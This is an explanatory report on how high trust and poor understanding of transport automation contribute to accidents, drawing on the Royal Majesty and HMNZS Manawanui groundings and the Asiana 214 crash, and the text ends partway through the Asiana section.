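# High trust and poor understanding of automation as a cause of dangerous transport situations

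## The claim and the terms it uses

Automation in transport is equipment that does part of a task a person would otherwise do. An autopilot holds an aircraft's altitude or steers a ship along a planned track, a signalling computer sets routes for trains, and a driver assistance system keeps a car in its lane. Most of this equipment still needs an operator, meaning the driver, pilot, ship's officer or signaller who works with or supervises it. The operator decides when to switch the equipment on, watches what it does, and takes over when it cannot handle a situation. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have been asking since at least the early 1980s why operators sometimes take over late or not at all.

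In *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation*, Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues (2020) at Delft University of Technology reviewed research on road, air, sea and rail transport. They concluded that dangerous situations can arise especially when high trust in automation is "combined with not understanding how automation works". They gave three examples: the automation behaves in a way the operator did not expect, the operator does not recognise that it has failed, or the operator responds to the failure too slowly. They judged the finding transferable to all four kinds of transport.

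The claim is about high trust combined with poor understanding, so it is compatible with high trust that does no harm and with automation accidents that have other causes. It is also partly an inference. Just before making it, Papadimitriou and colleagues cite studies that mostly concern excessive trust, which the studies link to slower reactions, longer takeovers and riskier driving. They cite no experiment there that varied both trust and understanding.

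### Basic terms

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, here the automation, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. For example, a ship's officer trusts the autopilot if they expect it to hold the track all night.

Reliance is what the operator does. The same officer relies on the autopilot by doing paperwork and leaving the steering to it. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance because other factors also affect whether an operator relies on automation, such as workload, self-confidence and the time it takes to switch the equipment on. An overworked pilot may rely on an autopilot without trusting it much. Overreliance means using automation without proper monitoring, or where it was not designed to work. *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system*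 (Liu and Hiraoka, 2019) gives the example of a driver who uses lane keeping on a road with unclear lane lines, perhaps without knowing that the system needs its cameras to find them.

Understanding is the operator's working knowledge of what the automation does in each mode, which inputs it uses, and when it stops working. Researchers often call this knowledge a mental model. For example, adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead. Drivers understand it if they know that some versions release control below a minimum speed and that it is not an emergency brake.

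A mode is a state of the automation that determines how it responds to a given input or event. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes a cockpit in which pilots enter a rate of descent and an angle of descent through the same display. An entry for 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same as one for 2.5 degrees, and the active mode determines which one the aircraft follows. A pilot who acts as if the aircraft were in the other mode commits a mode error.

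Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. For example, a ship's officer has situation awareness when they see a radar echo, recognise it as a ferry on a crossing course and expect it to pass close ahead in ten minutes.

Complacency is reduced monitoring of automation that has usually worked, as when a train driver stops checking a speed display that has never been wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that it occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

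How much a car's driver has to do depends on the level of automation. The engineering body SAE International numbers these levels, and the two that matter here both rely on the driver as a fallback. At Level 2, partial driving automation, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and deals with whatever the system misses. At Level 3, conditional automation, the system also monitors the road under limited conditions, and the driver only has to be ready to take over.

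### Trust without understanding, and the reverse

People's trust in equipment often doesn't match what they know about it. Lee and See explain this by noting that trust can rest on performance (what the automation has done so far), process (how it works) or purpose (why its designers built it). A driver can trust a system deeply because of its performance and know almost nothing about the process. Some of this ignorance is unavoidable because, as Lee and See point out, people rely on trust when automation is too complex for anyone to understand completely. The Delft claim is therefore useful only if it concerns gaps in knowledge that matter for safety, such as not knowing about a limit the operator is likely to meet.

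There is some direct evidence that trust in automation and understanding of it can change separately. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, drivers had a more accurate mental model of the cruise control after they experienced it failing, but their trust in it did not change.

The doctoral thesis *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes* reports a longer test, in which 51 people drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times over six weeks, all with identical adaptive cruise control. One group had read a correct description of the system, another an idealised description that left out its problems, and a third a description that included problems which never occurred. Trust grew steadily in the correctly informed group, even though those drivers encountered the system's limits while driving. Trust fell from drive to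 drive, without recovering, in the group that had read the idealised description. Telling people about a system's limits therefore need not reduce their trust, at least when their experience matches the description.

If trust and understanding can vary separately, four combinations are possible, and each predicts different behaviour.

| | Good understanding | Poor understanding |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Uses the automation where it works, watches more closely near its limits, takes over early | Uses it almost anywhere, watches little, and meets its limits unprepared |
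| Low trust | Uses it sparingly or double-checks it, and loses some of the benefit | Leaves it off, ignores valid warnings, or intervenes at the wrong moment |

The Delft claim concerns high trust combined with poor understanding. The table simplifies a good deal, since trust and understanding both come in degrees and reliance depends on more than trust. Low trust does not make up for poor understanding, because a wary pilot who does not know the modes can still make a mode error.

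Knowledge also has to be available at the right moment. Sarter and Woods had twenty airline pilots fly a simulated mission that included an aborted take-off. Of these pilots, 65% did not realize that the autothrottle was automatically controlling engine thrust, so they did not disconnect it. In the debriefing, 15% of that group could describe which mode settings had been active during the take-off. Sarter and Woods call such knowledge inert, because the pilots had it but did not apply it. Only four of the twenty managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of them said he was trying to follow standard procedure and had not understood what the automation was doing. A good procedure can evidently protect an operator whose understanding is poor, provided it covers the situation.

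### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is how closely trust matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the automation's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. For example, a driver who expects cruise control to stop for an obstacle it cannot detect overtrusts it. Lee and See add two measures because a person's trust can be about right overall but wrong in situations that matter.

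Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. An officer might serve on two ships, only one of which has an autopilot that works well in heavy seas. If the officer trusts both autopilots almost equally, the resolution is poor because a large difference in capability has produced only a small difference in trust.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the automation or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a pilot may trust the autopilot to hold altitude but not to manage speed in a certain descent mode. With high temporal specificity, a driver's trust in lane keeping drops when low sun shines into the camera and recovers when the road turns away from the sun. With low specificity, a person applies one general impression to every function and condition.

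Suppose, for example, that a fleet of cars with a lane-keeping system drives 100,000 one-kilometre stretches of road, and that 100 of these run through roadworks where old and new lane lines cross.

| Invented figures | Stretches | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road | 99,900 | 5 | 99.995% |
| Roadworks with crossing lines | 100 | 95 | 5% |
| All roads | 100,000 | 100 | 99.9% |

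The system works 99.9% of the time but almost always fails at the roadworks. If such roadworks turn up at random on one stretch in a thousand, a driver who has covered 500 stretches has a 61% chance of never having met them (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61), and has probably never seen the system fail. If the driver's trust matches the 99.9% exactly, it is well calibrated to the average, but at the next roadworks the true risk of failure will be 950 times the 0.1% the driver expects.

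Driving more kilometres on ordinary roads will not correct this, because it teaches drivers how the system performs on average. A driver who knows that the system steers by the lane lines can work out that two sets of lines will cause trouble without having seen it happen. Drivers can also learn about such a condition from experience, but only by encountering it. In the simulator experiment in *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, drivers had a visual side task throughout. Correctly informed drivers did less of it when approaching a situation that the cruise control might not handle. Drivers who knew nothing of the limits began to cut back on it only after first encountering one.

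Drivers can also lose knowledge they started with when their use of a system is uneventful. For the same thesis, fifteen drivers read the owner's manual of a real car with adaptive cruise control, then drove it along the same route ten times in two months. Limits they did not encounter tended to disappear from their mental models. *Mental Model Evolvement During Drivers' First Experience with Conditionally Automated Driving Systems* (Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth, 2025) used a questionnaire to study 29 first-time users of Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, on a German motorway. After a short instructional video and one drive, the drivers' beliefs about the system were more accurate than before, but less complete than straight after the video, particularly about limits that had not come up during the drive. The two road studies agree, though both groups were small and questionnaire answers are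 not the same as behaviour in an emergency.

### Three routes to harm

Each of the dangerous results in the Delft claim has its own sequence of events.

Unexpected behaviour starts with a wrong prediction. The operator believes that the automation is in one mode, or that it will respond to an input in a certain way, and acts on that belief, but the automation does something else. Because the operator trusts it and expects no change, he or she is not looking at the display that would show the difference. Sarter and Woods reconstruct the 1990 crash of an airliner at Bangalore in this way, though they infer what the pilot knew and expected. The pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude selected earlier. Only within that range did such an entry switch the automation into open descent, a mode in which the engines go to idle and the aircraft keeps its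 speed by pitching down. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines idling. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to operators who misidentify the current mode, do not understand how it behaves, or have difficulty predicting what the automation will do.

An unrecognised failure can occur without any wrong action by the operator. The automation loses an input or drifts out of its working range, but it keeps running and its displays look normal. An independent check, such as a second instrument or a look out of the window, would reveal the fault. A trusting operator sees no reason to check, and an operator who does not know which inputs the automation uses may not know what to check. Bainbridge (1983) noted in *Ironies of Automation* that automatic control can hide a developing fault by correcting for its effects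 until it can correct no further. An autopilot that holds the wings level against a growing fuel imbalance would be an example. She advised designers that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

Bainbridge also gives a reason not to blame every missed failure on trust. She writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. If so, a sceptical operator with an excellent mental model would also miss some silent failures late in a long watch, and only an alarm would help.

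An operator who notices at once that something is wrong can still respond late. Takeover time runs from the need or request for manual control to the operator's first effective action. In that time the operator has to perceive the problem, work out what is going on, decide what to do, and get hands and feet to the controls. Poor understanding makes it take longer to work out what is going on. High trust may have left the operator with little current information about the situation, and with hands and feet away from the controls.

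In a hypothetical case, a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) approaches a stationary obstacle 150 metres ahead, and hard braking will stop it in about 65 metres. A driver who takes over after two seconds has 90 metres left and can stop in time, but one who spends two more seconds wondering why the car is not slowing has 30 metres left and cannot. In a study of 78 drivers published by the AAA Foundation, those with weak mental models of adaptive cruise control also responded later and came closer to danger.

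### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge argued that automation itself produces poor understanding in the operator. She was writing mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks, and she began with the tasks that remain once engineers have automated everything they can. The operator has to monitor the equipment and take over when it fails, but loses the everyday practice needed to do either.

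Manual skill deteriorates first, especially the fine judgement of how much to correct and when. A formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may no longer be skilled at manual control. Such an operator tends to overcorrect, and then has trouble telling whether the instruments show a fault in the system or the effect of a clumsy correction. Yet operators usually take over when something is already wrong, and they then need more skill and a lighter workload than average.

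People also recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and in Bainbridge's view this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked. She thought people would retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

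An operator who monitors automation also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over from automation quickly must act on minimal information. A ship's officer may sometimes have minutes to catch up, while a driver at motorway speed has seconds.

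If Bainbridge is right, a long run of faultless operation contributes to both high trust and poor understanding. It gives operators good reason to trust the equipment while depriving them of the practice that maintains their knowledge of its limits. According to material for a NASA lecture, a higher degree of automation brings a greater benefit while it works and a greater problem when it fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in operator training.

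## Two ship groundings: Royal Majesty in 1995 and Manawanui in 2024

The cruise ship Royal Majesty had sailed for three years with a satellite navigation system that its officers considered better than any other position instrument on board. On 9 June 1995 the system lost its satellite signal about an hour after the ship left Bermuda. Nobody noticed until the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, more than 33 hours later. The case is useful because investigators gathered evidence on both what the officers trusted and what they did not know.

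HMNZS Manawanui, a survey ship of the Royal New Zealand Navy, hit a reef off Samoa on 5 October 2024. Its crew noticed within about a minute that the ship was not turning, but they thought the thrusters had failed and did not realize the autopilot was still steering. The case shows poor understanding of automation more clearly than high trust in it.

### A loose cable and a change of mode

Royal Majesty left St George's, Bermuda, at noon with 1,509 people on board, bound for Boston. The trip was 677 nautical miles and normally took about 41 hours. (All distances at sea below are in nautical miles, each 1.85 km.) The navigator had tested the equipment before departure and found it in "perfect" condition.

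According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the ship's GPS antenna pulled away from its connector about 52 minutes after departure. The signal came back briefly and then stopped for good at about 13:12. The NTSB could not establish why the cable came loose. It lay unsecured on the roof of the bridge, where people sometimes walked, and someone had painted over it at least twice.

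Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched automatically to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its last known position, its heading (from the gyrocompass) and its speed (from the speed log). The estimate did not account for wind and current pushing the ship off course.

The receiver signalled the change in several ways. It gave a one-second series of chirps, like a wristwatch alarm. For the rest of the trip, its display showed SOL, meaning that it had no satellite solution, and DR, for dead reckoning. It marked its position data as invalid in the messages it sent to other equipment. It also closed a switch that could have set off a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

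The officers could easily miss the chirps and the letters. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the central console where the officer on watch spent most of the time. *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) notes that the letters were about one-sixth the size of the position figures, which looked the same in both modes. All the watch officers testified that they had not seen SOL or DR on this trip, although they had seen the letters before and knew what they meant.

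### Why the autopilot accepted the position

The autopilot steered the ship along a programmed track and corrected for wind and current, as long as it received a correct position. It used one position receiver at a time, and the crew had selected GPS, as usual.

Each message from the receiver carried a code for the type of device that sent it. The receiver used the GPS code even during dead reckoning, because the industry standard had no code for that mode. Raytheon, which made the receiver, relied on the "invalid" mark to warn other equipment. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank fields, stop sending, or repeat the same position. It had not programmed the autopilot to read the "invalid" mark, so the autopilot treated the estimates as satellite positions. The NTSB held that STN Atlas should have programmed it to read the mark, since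 the company claimed compatibility with the standard.

The autopilot had a safeguard called the position-fix alarm. The autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate of the ship's position and sounded a loud alarm if this was more than 200 metres from the position given by the receiver. This check works when the receiver has satellite signals, but after the cable failed, both positions came from the same gyrocompass and speed log.

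Suppose a ship heads north at 14 knots (14 nautical miles an hour) for one hour while wind and current push it half a mile west. Both estimates place it 14 miles due north of where it started, so they agree even though both are wrong by half a mile. The alarm could not have detected the drift however long the trip lasted. The map on the radar screen looked right for the same reason. The autopilot kept the estimated position on the planned track while the real ship moved away from it.

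In previous months the ship's superstructure had sometimes blocked the satellite signals for a few minutes. The calculated position then jumped about, the map on the radar screen jumped with it, and the position-fix alarm usually sounded. The crew called this "chopping", and had worked out by trial and error which autopilot mode to select before they acknowledged the alarm. They complained much less about it after the cruise line moved the antenna in February 1995. The crew had learned from chopping that bad GPS data came with a jumping map and an alarm, but the broken cable produced neither, contrary to Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously.

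### Half a mile an hour

The ship grounded at 22:25 on 10 June, about 17 miles west of its intended track. The NTSB says the crew missed the error for more than 34 hours, which fits the time since departure. From the first loss of signal it was about 33½ hours, so the average drift was:

17 miles ÷ 33.5 hours ≈ 0.5 miles an hour

For a ship making 14 knots, this is like steering two degrees off course. The NTSB calculated that the wind could have produced a current of 0.32 knots, which would carry a ship about 8 miles in 24 hours. Over the whole period, that current would account for roughly 11 of the 17 miles, and the wind pushing on the ship's tall sides would have added to the drift.

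The officers missed the error partly because a drift of half a mile an hour is hard to notice on the open ocean. The master had also ordered them to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour as a check on the automation, but they copied each position from the GPS receiver, which was part of that automation, so the plots showed no error.

Loran-C, an independent navigation system in the same room, used radio signals from stations on land. The navigator expected it to agree with GPS to within half a mile to a mile near Bermuda, and to within about 500 metres near the US coast. The drift would therefore have looked like normal disagreement for the first hour or two. If the drift was steady, it had reached about 1.5 miles by the first change of watch at 16:00, and 12 miles after a full day. A proper comparison of the two systems at any time on the second day would have exposed it.

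The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because the error should have been about 14 miles by then. The NTSB found no sign of a fault in the Loran-C receiver, which showed the correct position after the grounding. It concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking. Lützhöft and Dekker point out that judging a distance from two sets of coordinates without plotting them takes real mental effort. That could explain why an officer missed a difference of two miles, but it explains a difference of 14 miles less well.

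The depth sounder's alarm was normally set to go off when there were less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but it was still at the harbour setting of 0 metres. With the usual setting, it might have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. He could also have displayed the depth on the console by pressing a button. The radar would have shown Nantucket if he had set it to a range of 12 miles instead of 6.

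### The cues the officers explained away

Several signs that did not depend on GPS reached the bridge in the last four hours.

| Time | What the crew saw or heard | Likely source | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:45–19:20 | A radar echo where they expected the BA buoy, at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes | The AR buoy, 15 miles from the BA buoy | The chief officer took it for the BA buoy |
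| From about 20:30 | A yellow light, then several high red lights | For the red lights, radio towers on Nantucket | The second officer acknowledged the lookouts' reports but did nothing more |
| 20:42–20:46 | Radio calls from fishing boats to a "cruise boat" | Boats that had seen a cruise ship in the wrong place | Nobody answered as the ship being called |
| Around 21:20 | No sign of the next buoy, BB | The ship was far to the west of it | The second officer later told the master he had seen it |
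| Shortly after 22:10 | Blue and white water ahead | Probably waves breaking over shoals | The second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing more |

The first of these was bad luck. The AR buoy appeared on the radar at about the time, bearing and distance the chief officer expected for the BA buoy, and it coincided with the BA buoy's mark on the radar map. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the buoy itself. He told the master that the ship had passed the BA buoy, but not that he had identified it only by radar. The second officer then took over the watch with no reason to doubt the position.

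The second officer testified that he reported the BB buoy because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He thought perhaps the radar had failed to pick up the buoy, and he went on trusting the GPS.

The radio calls were a poor warning because they did not sound urgent, the fishermen spoke Portuguese to each other, and the position they gave was about 17 miles from where the second officer believed he was. It is also uncertain whether he heard the calls. The NTSB considered it reasonable that he did not respond.

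At about 22:20 the ship suddenly veered. The master ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar, set to a range of 12 miles, and saw that Nantucket was less than 10 miles away. He ordered hard right rudder, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond. No one was injured. The damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

### Overreliance or missing feedback

The NTSB listed the watch officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system first among the probable causes. It also listed the cruise line's failure to train them, flaws in the design of the system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. The NTSB considered the officers to be "sailing the map display" instead of using navigation marks and their lookouts.

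Lützhöft and Dekker object that this explains the accident mainly by what the officers should have done. They assume that people act reasonably given what they know, what they are trying to do and where their attention is. They distinguish between data that was available and data that people could really observe. The letters DR were available throughout the trip, but an officer who went to the receiver for a position would read the position and leave. They argue that a good display helps people see what they did not expect. They also ask why anyone would install a warning system if relying on it is a mistake.

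They apply the same reasoning to the final hours. Reducing the radar range is normal practice near land, for example, because it makes nearby dangers easier to see. The master's visits to the bridge may have reassured the second officer, since the master looked at the same map and changed nothing.

Their account best explains the failure and the day that followed. Three watch officers and the master all missed the change of mode, which suggests that the problem went beyond one careless person. The NTSB's findings support this, as it concluded that an external alarm, or one the crew had to silence by hand, would have alerted the officers shortly after they left Bermuda. Such an alarm would have worked whoever was on watch. Lützhöft and Dekker also suggest that the busy departure drowned out the chirps. This is less convincing, because the harbour pilot had left at about 12:30, some 20 minutes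 before the first loss of signal.

The NTSB's argument about the last two hours is stronger. Better feedback from the receiver would have helped then too, but even without it the officers could see the lights and the white water and could notice that the buoy was missing. The master had instructed officers in writing to call him if they failed to sight a navigation mark on time. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that the second officer may have regarded reporting the buoy as the same as reporting the ship's position. Even if he did, his false report deprived the master of a chance to investigate.

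Both sides agree that trust was high. Lützhöft and Dekker write that "everyone trusted the radar map, the GPS, and the position-fix alarm", but they deny that this trust was unreasonable, given what the officers knew.

Sources disagree about what the officers knew. The NTSB cites a lack of knowledge about the receiver's dead-reckoning mode, whereas Lützhöft and Dekker say that the whole bridge crew knew how the mode worked. The testimony suggests that these accounts are compatible. The officers knew what DR meant and had seen it during chopping, but they probably did not know that the receiver could keep sending estimates to the autopilot without setting off the position-fix alarm. The NTSB thought it likely that they were unaware of this.

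Their training gave them little opportunity to learn it. The second officer had joined the ship on 1 May 1995 and had three weeks of on-the-job training, which also covered his other duties. He had no classroom or simulator training on the bridge system and was not tested on what he had learned. STN Atlas offered a course, but the cruise line had not bought it and no regulation required it. The manufacturer's manual warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that performed faultlessly.

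Royal Majesty therefore fits the Delft claim well. An officer who trusted GPS less would probably have compared it with Loran-C, and one who understood the alarm would have known that its silence proved nothing. Either might have prevented the grounding, but so might a louder alarm. The evidence also calls for some caution. The NTSB had no power to question witnesses itself and relied on a Coast Guard hearing, so what we know about the officers' trust comes mostly from their own testimony after the accident.

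### Manawanui: an autopilot the crew thought was off

Manawanui was surveying uncharted water near Sinalei Reef, on the south coast of the Samoan island of Upolu, before a meeting of Commonwealth heads of government. It had 75 people on board. Its main propulsion came from two azimuth thrusters, propeller units that swivel to push the ship in any direction.

The ship was sailing back and forth along survey lines, and the bridge crew repeatedly switched between autopilot and manual control. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* inferred the mode from thruster movements in the voyage data recorder. Under autopilot, the starboard thruster steered while the port one stayed in line with the ship. On this evidence, the mode changed four times between 18:04 and 18:13.

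| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:11:13 | The ship turns to a heading of 340°, towards land, under manual control |
| About 18:13:08 | The ship goes back to autopilot, which holds 340° |
| 18:14:47 | The officer of the watch tries to turn to starboard, but the thrusters do not follow |
| 18:15:20 | An alarm sounds on the electronic chart, and nobody comments on it |
| 18:15:57 | The officer reports "no steering to starboard" |
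| 18:16:43 | The officer orders the thrusters astern and raises power to 80% |
| 18:17:00 | Power reaches 100%, but the thrusters still push the ship ahead |
| 18:17:20 | The commanding officer arrives on the bridge |
| 18:17:59 | The ship hits the reef at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:19:30 | The ship is almost stationary, 365 metres further on |
| 18:27:34 | Somebody asks whether to take the ship out of autopilot |
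| 18:27:40 | The autopilot is off and the crew regain control of the thrusters |

The ship hit the reef a little over three minutes after the first failed turn, and the crew took nearly ten more minutes to find out why the turn had failed. They could not free the ship, and at 18:46 the commanding officer told them to prepare to abandon it. Everyone got off safely. The ship caught fire and sank the next morning.

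The attempts to stop the ship made matters worse. The recorder data suggest that the thrusters responded to the commands for more power but not to the commands to change direction. At 18:15 the ship was roughly half a mile from the reef and moving at about 6 knots. At that speed it would have reached the reef in about five minutes, but it accelerated and took about three.

In the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024), the Chief of Navy, Rear Admiral Garin Golding, said that the crew mistook the lack of response for a failure of thruster control. The crew had reason to suspect the thrusters, because a thruster defect had delayed the ship's departure from New Zealand a week earlier. The officer of the watch and the supervising officer had also been discussing machinery breakdown drills about a minute before the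 failed turn. This may have made a breakdown the first explanation to come to mind, though that is conjecture.

The crew wrongly diagnosed a thruster failure, but the procedure for one would still have restored control, because its first step was to take the ship out of autopilot. They did not carry out the procedure, and DW quoted Golding as saying that the check for manual control "did not occur". In Sarter and Woods's experiment, a procedure did protect a pilot despite the pilot's poor understanding of the automation.

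### What the inquiry found about training

The New Zealand Defence Force inquiry listed training and experience among twelve factors that made the grounding more likely. The Navy uses a "platform endorsement" to certify that an officer understands a particular ship's systems, procedures and handling. The commanding officer did not have one for Manawanui, although the rules required it. The supervising officer did not have one either, and had not finished all the courses on azimuth thrusters.

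The officer of the watch, who was in charge of the ship's movements, did have the endorsement, so missing certificates cannot explain the first mistake, though they may help explain why the people who should have caught it did not.

The crew had also had little practice together. The ship had not completed a work-up, the Navy's programme for preparing a crew for operations, since entering service. The crew had planned drills for engineering failures that same morning, but did not hold them because the ship was close to the reef. In the New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025), Golding added that the Navy's ships have little in common, so people have to adapt to new procedures each time they change ships.

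### Whether trust played a part

The evidence for high trust in Manawanui's autopilot is weak. The officer of the watch was giving commands, quickly noticed that they had no effect, and said so, rather than neglecting a system that he expected to do the work. He could hardly have trusted the autopilot to help if he believed it was off.

Somebody had earlier put the ship on autopilot while it was heading for a reef less than a mile away. This was risky, and it arguably implies some trust that the autopilot would hold the course and release it in time. But there is no sign that anyone overestimated what the autopilot could do, and it held the course exactly as set.

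Poor understanding and the missed procedure seem to have been enough to cause the Manawanui grounding. The poor understanding differed from that on Royal Majesty, where the officers lacked a fact about how their equipment worked. At 18:27:43 the recorder on Manawanui picked up someone saying "it was in auto and I didn't realise". This suggests a mode error by someone who may have known well what the autopilot does, but did not know that it was on. More knowledge about autopilots might not have helped, but a clearer sign of the active mode, or a practised habit of switching to manual control first, probably would have. Lower trust would have made little difference, since the crew already suspected that the machinery had failed.

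## Asiana Airlines Flight 214 and the autothrottle its crew misunderstood

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco International Airport in clear weather and light wind. Three of the 291 passengers died. The aircraft should have approached at 137 knots, but it had slowed to 103 while its pilots believed the autothrottle was holding the speed.

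*Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings* (Thomas, 2014) quotes Christopher Hart, then the NTSB's acting chairman, as saying that "the flight crew over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted". This is very close to the Delft claim. Nothing on the aircraft had failed, unlike on Royal Majesty, where a cable came loose. The autothrottle worked as designed, but the crew expected it to behave differently.

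### How the autothrottle works

An autothrottle uses motors to move the levers that set engine thrust. In speed mode, it adds or reduces thrust to hold the airspeed the pilots have selected. The autopilot can also hold speed while thrust stays fixed, by raising the nose to slow down or lowering it to speed up. The active modes determine which method the aircraft uses.

| Active modes | Thrust | What controls speed |
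|---|---|---|
| Vertical speed, with the autothrottle in speed mode | The autothrottle varies it | The autothrottle |
| Flight level change | The autothrottle sets climb thrust or idle | The autopilot, by raising or lowering the nose |
| HOLD, autopilot on in flight level change | The levers stay where they are | The autopilot |
| HOLD, autopilot off | The levers stay where they are | The pilot |

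Pilots use flight level change mode to reach a selected altitude. The autothrottle sets climb thrust if that altitude is above the aircraft and idle if it is below. It goes into HOLD if a pilot overrides the levers by hand, or once they have been at idle for two seconds during a descent in this mode. Its motors then disengage, and the levers stay where they are until a pilot moves them or another mode takes over. Cox, a former airline pilot who investigated the crash for the NTSB, writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that Boeing designed HOLD so that pilots could adjust thrust briefly without switching the autothrottle off.

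The 777 also had a protection that pilots call "wakeup". If the autothrottle was off and the aircraft stayed too slow for one second, the autothrottle switched itself on and added thrust. With the flaps set for landing, "too slow" meant 8 knots below the reference landing speed. Wakeup did not work in HOLD. Robert Sumwalt, then a member of the NTSB's board, wrote for Informa Markets that this created a paradox, because the aircraft was better protected from flying too slowly with the autothrottle disconnected than with it connected but in HOLD.

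### The approach to San Francisco

*Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) describes the approach, drawing on the NTSB's accident report. The pilot at the controls was a captain training on the 777. He had 9,684 flight hours but only 33.5 in the 777 before the flight, and his previous aircraft was the Airbus A320. The instructor in the right-hand seat commanded the flight and had over 3,200 hours in the 777, but was instructing for the first time. A relief first officer observed from the seat behind them.

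The glideslope, a radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway, was out of service, so the crew had to judge their descent by eye and from other instruments. The trainee captain had never done this in a 777 outside a simulator. Claims Journal's *Asiana Crash Pilot Set Throttles He Didn’t Understand to Idle* (2013) quotes him as telling investigators that he was "very concerned" about it.

An air traffic controller asked the crew to keep to 180 knots until 5 nautical miles from the runway, which left them little time to slow down. The standard approach path descends at 3 degrees, or about 300 feet per nautical mile. At 6 miles from the runway the aircraft should have been at about 1,800 feet, but it was at 2,600. The trainee captain had just reduced the rate of descent from 1,500 to 1,000 feet per minute, and the NTSB took this as a sign that he did not know how high they were.

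| Time or distance | Height | Airspeed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:21 local time | 6,300 ft | 210 knots | The controller clears the crew for a visual approach |
| 12 miles out | 4,300 ft | Slowing to 180 knots | The trainee captain selects a descent of 1,000 feet per minute, with the autothrottle in speed mode |
| 5.4 miles out | 2,250 ft | Above 150 knots | The aircraft is 450 feet too high |
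| About 77 seconds before impact | 1,500 ft | 169 knots | The trainee captain pulls the levers to idle, and the autothrottle goes into HOLD |
| About 35 seconds before impact | 500 ft | 137 knots | The aircraft passes down through the correct path with its engines still at idle |
| 0.7 miles out | 219 ft | About 130 knots | The lights beside the runway show that the aircraft is much too low |
| About 11 seconds before impact | Above 100 ft | 120 knots | A low-speed warning sounds |
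| About 7 seconds before impact | About 90 ft | About 110 knots | The instructor calls "speed" and pushes the levers forward |
| About 3 seconds before impact | 39 ft | 103 knots | The control column shakes to warn of a stall |

(The first two of the seconds are calculated from Cox's figures and from the timing of the last power increase in AIN's *Asiana 214*.)

The trainee captain made the mode error shortly after the 5.4-mile point. He had set the altitude selector to 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if the crew had to abandon the landing. Less than a minute later he selected flight level change, expecting it to reduce thrust and bring the aircraft down faster. But the aircraft was now below 3,000 feet, so the autothrottle increased thrust and the nose came up.

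He quickly disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers to idle and pushed the nose down. The autothrottle went into HOLD. With the autopilot off as well, no automatic system was controlling speed. HOLD appeared in green on a display in front of each pilot, but none of the three noticed it.

The change was easier to miss because the trainee captain did not announce that he had selected flight level change, though the airline's procedures required him to. The instructor was also probably busy changing the flap setting at that moment, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

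The crew then came close to correcting the error by accident. Each pilot had a flight director, which displays the pitch and bank to fly. With the autopilot off, switching off both flight directors would have returned the autothrottle to speed mode, and it would have held 137 knots. Asiana pilots had an informal practice of turning both off and then turning the instructor's or monitoring pilot's back on. On this approach, the crew never had both switches off at once. The NTSB's *Operational Factors* adds that Boeing's 777 operating and training manuals did not mention this reset.

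### What the pilots believed and what they had been told

The trainee captain told investigators that he thought the autothrottle was "always working". He believed it would keep holding the selected speed after he moved the thrust levers by hand, and that its wakeup function would in any case keep the aircraft above a safe minimum speed. Cox reports that shortly after the accident, all three pilots said the autothrottle should have engaged and held the speed.

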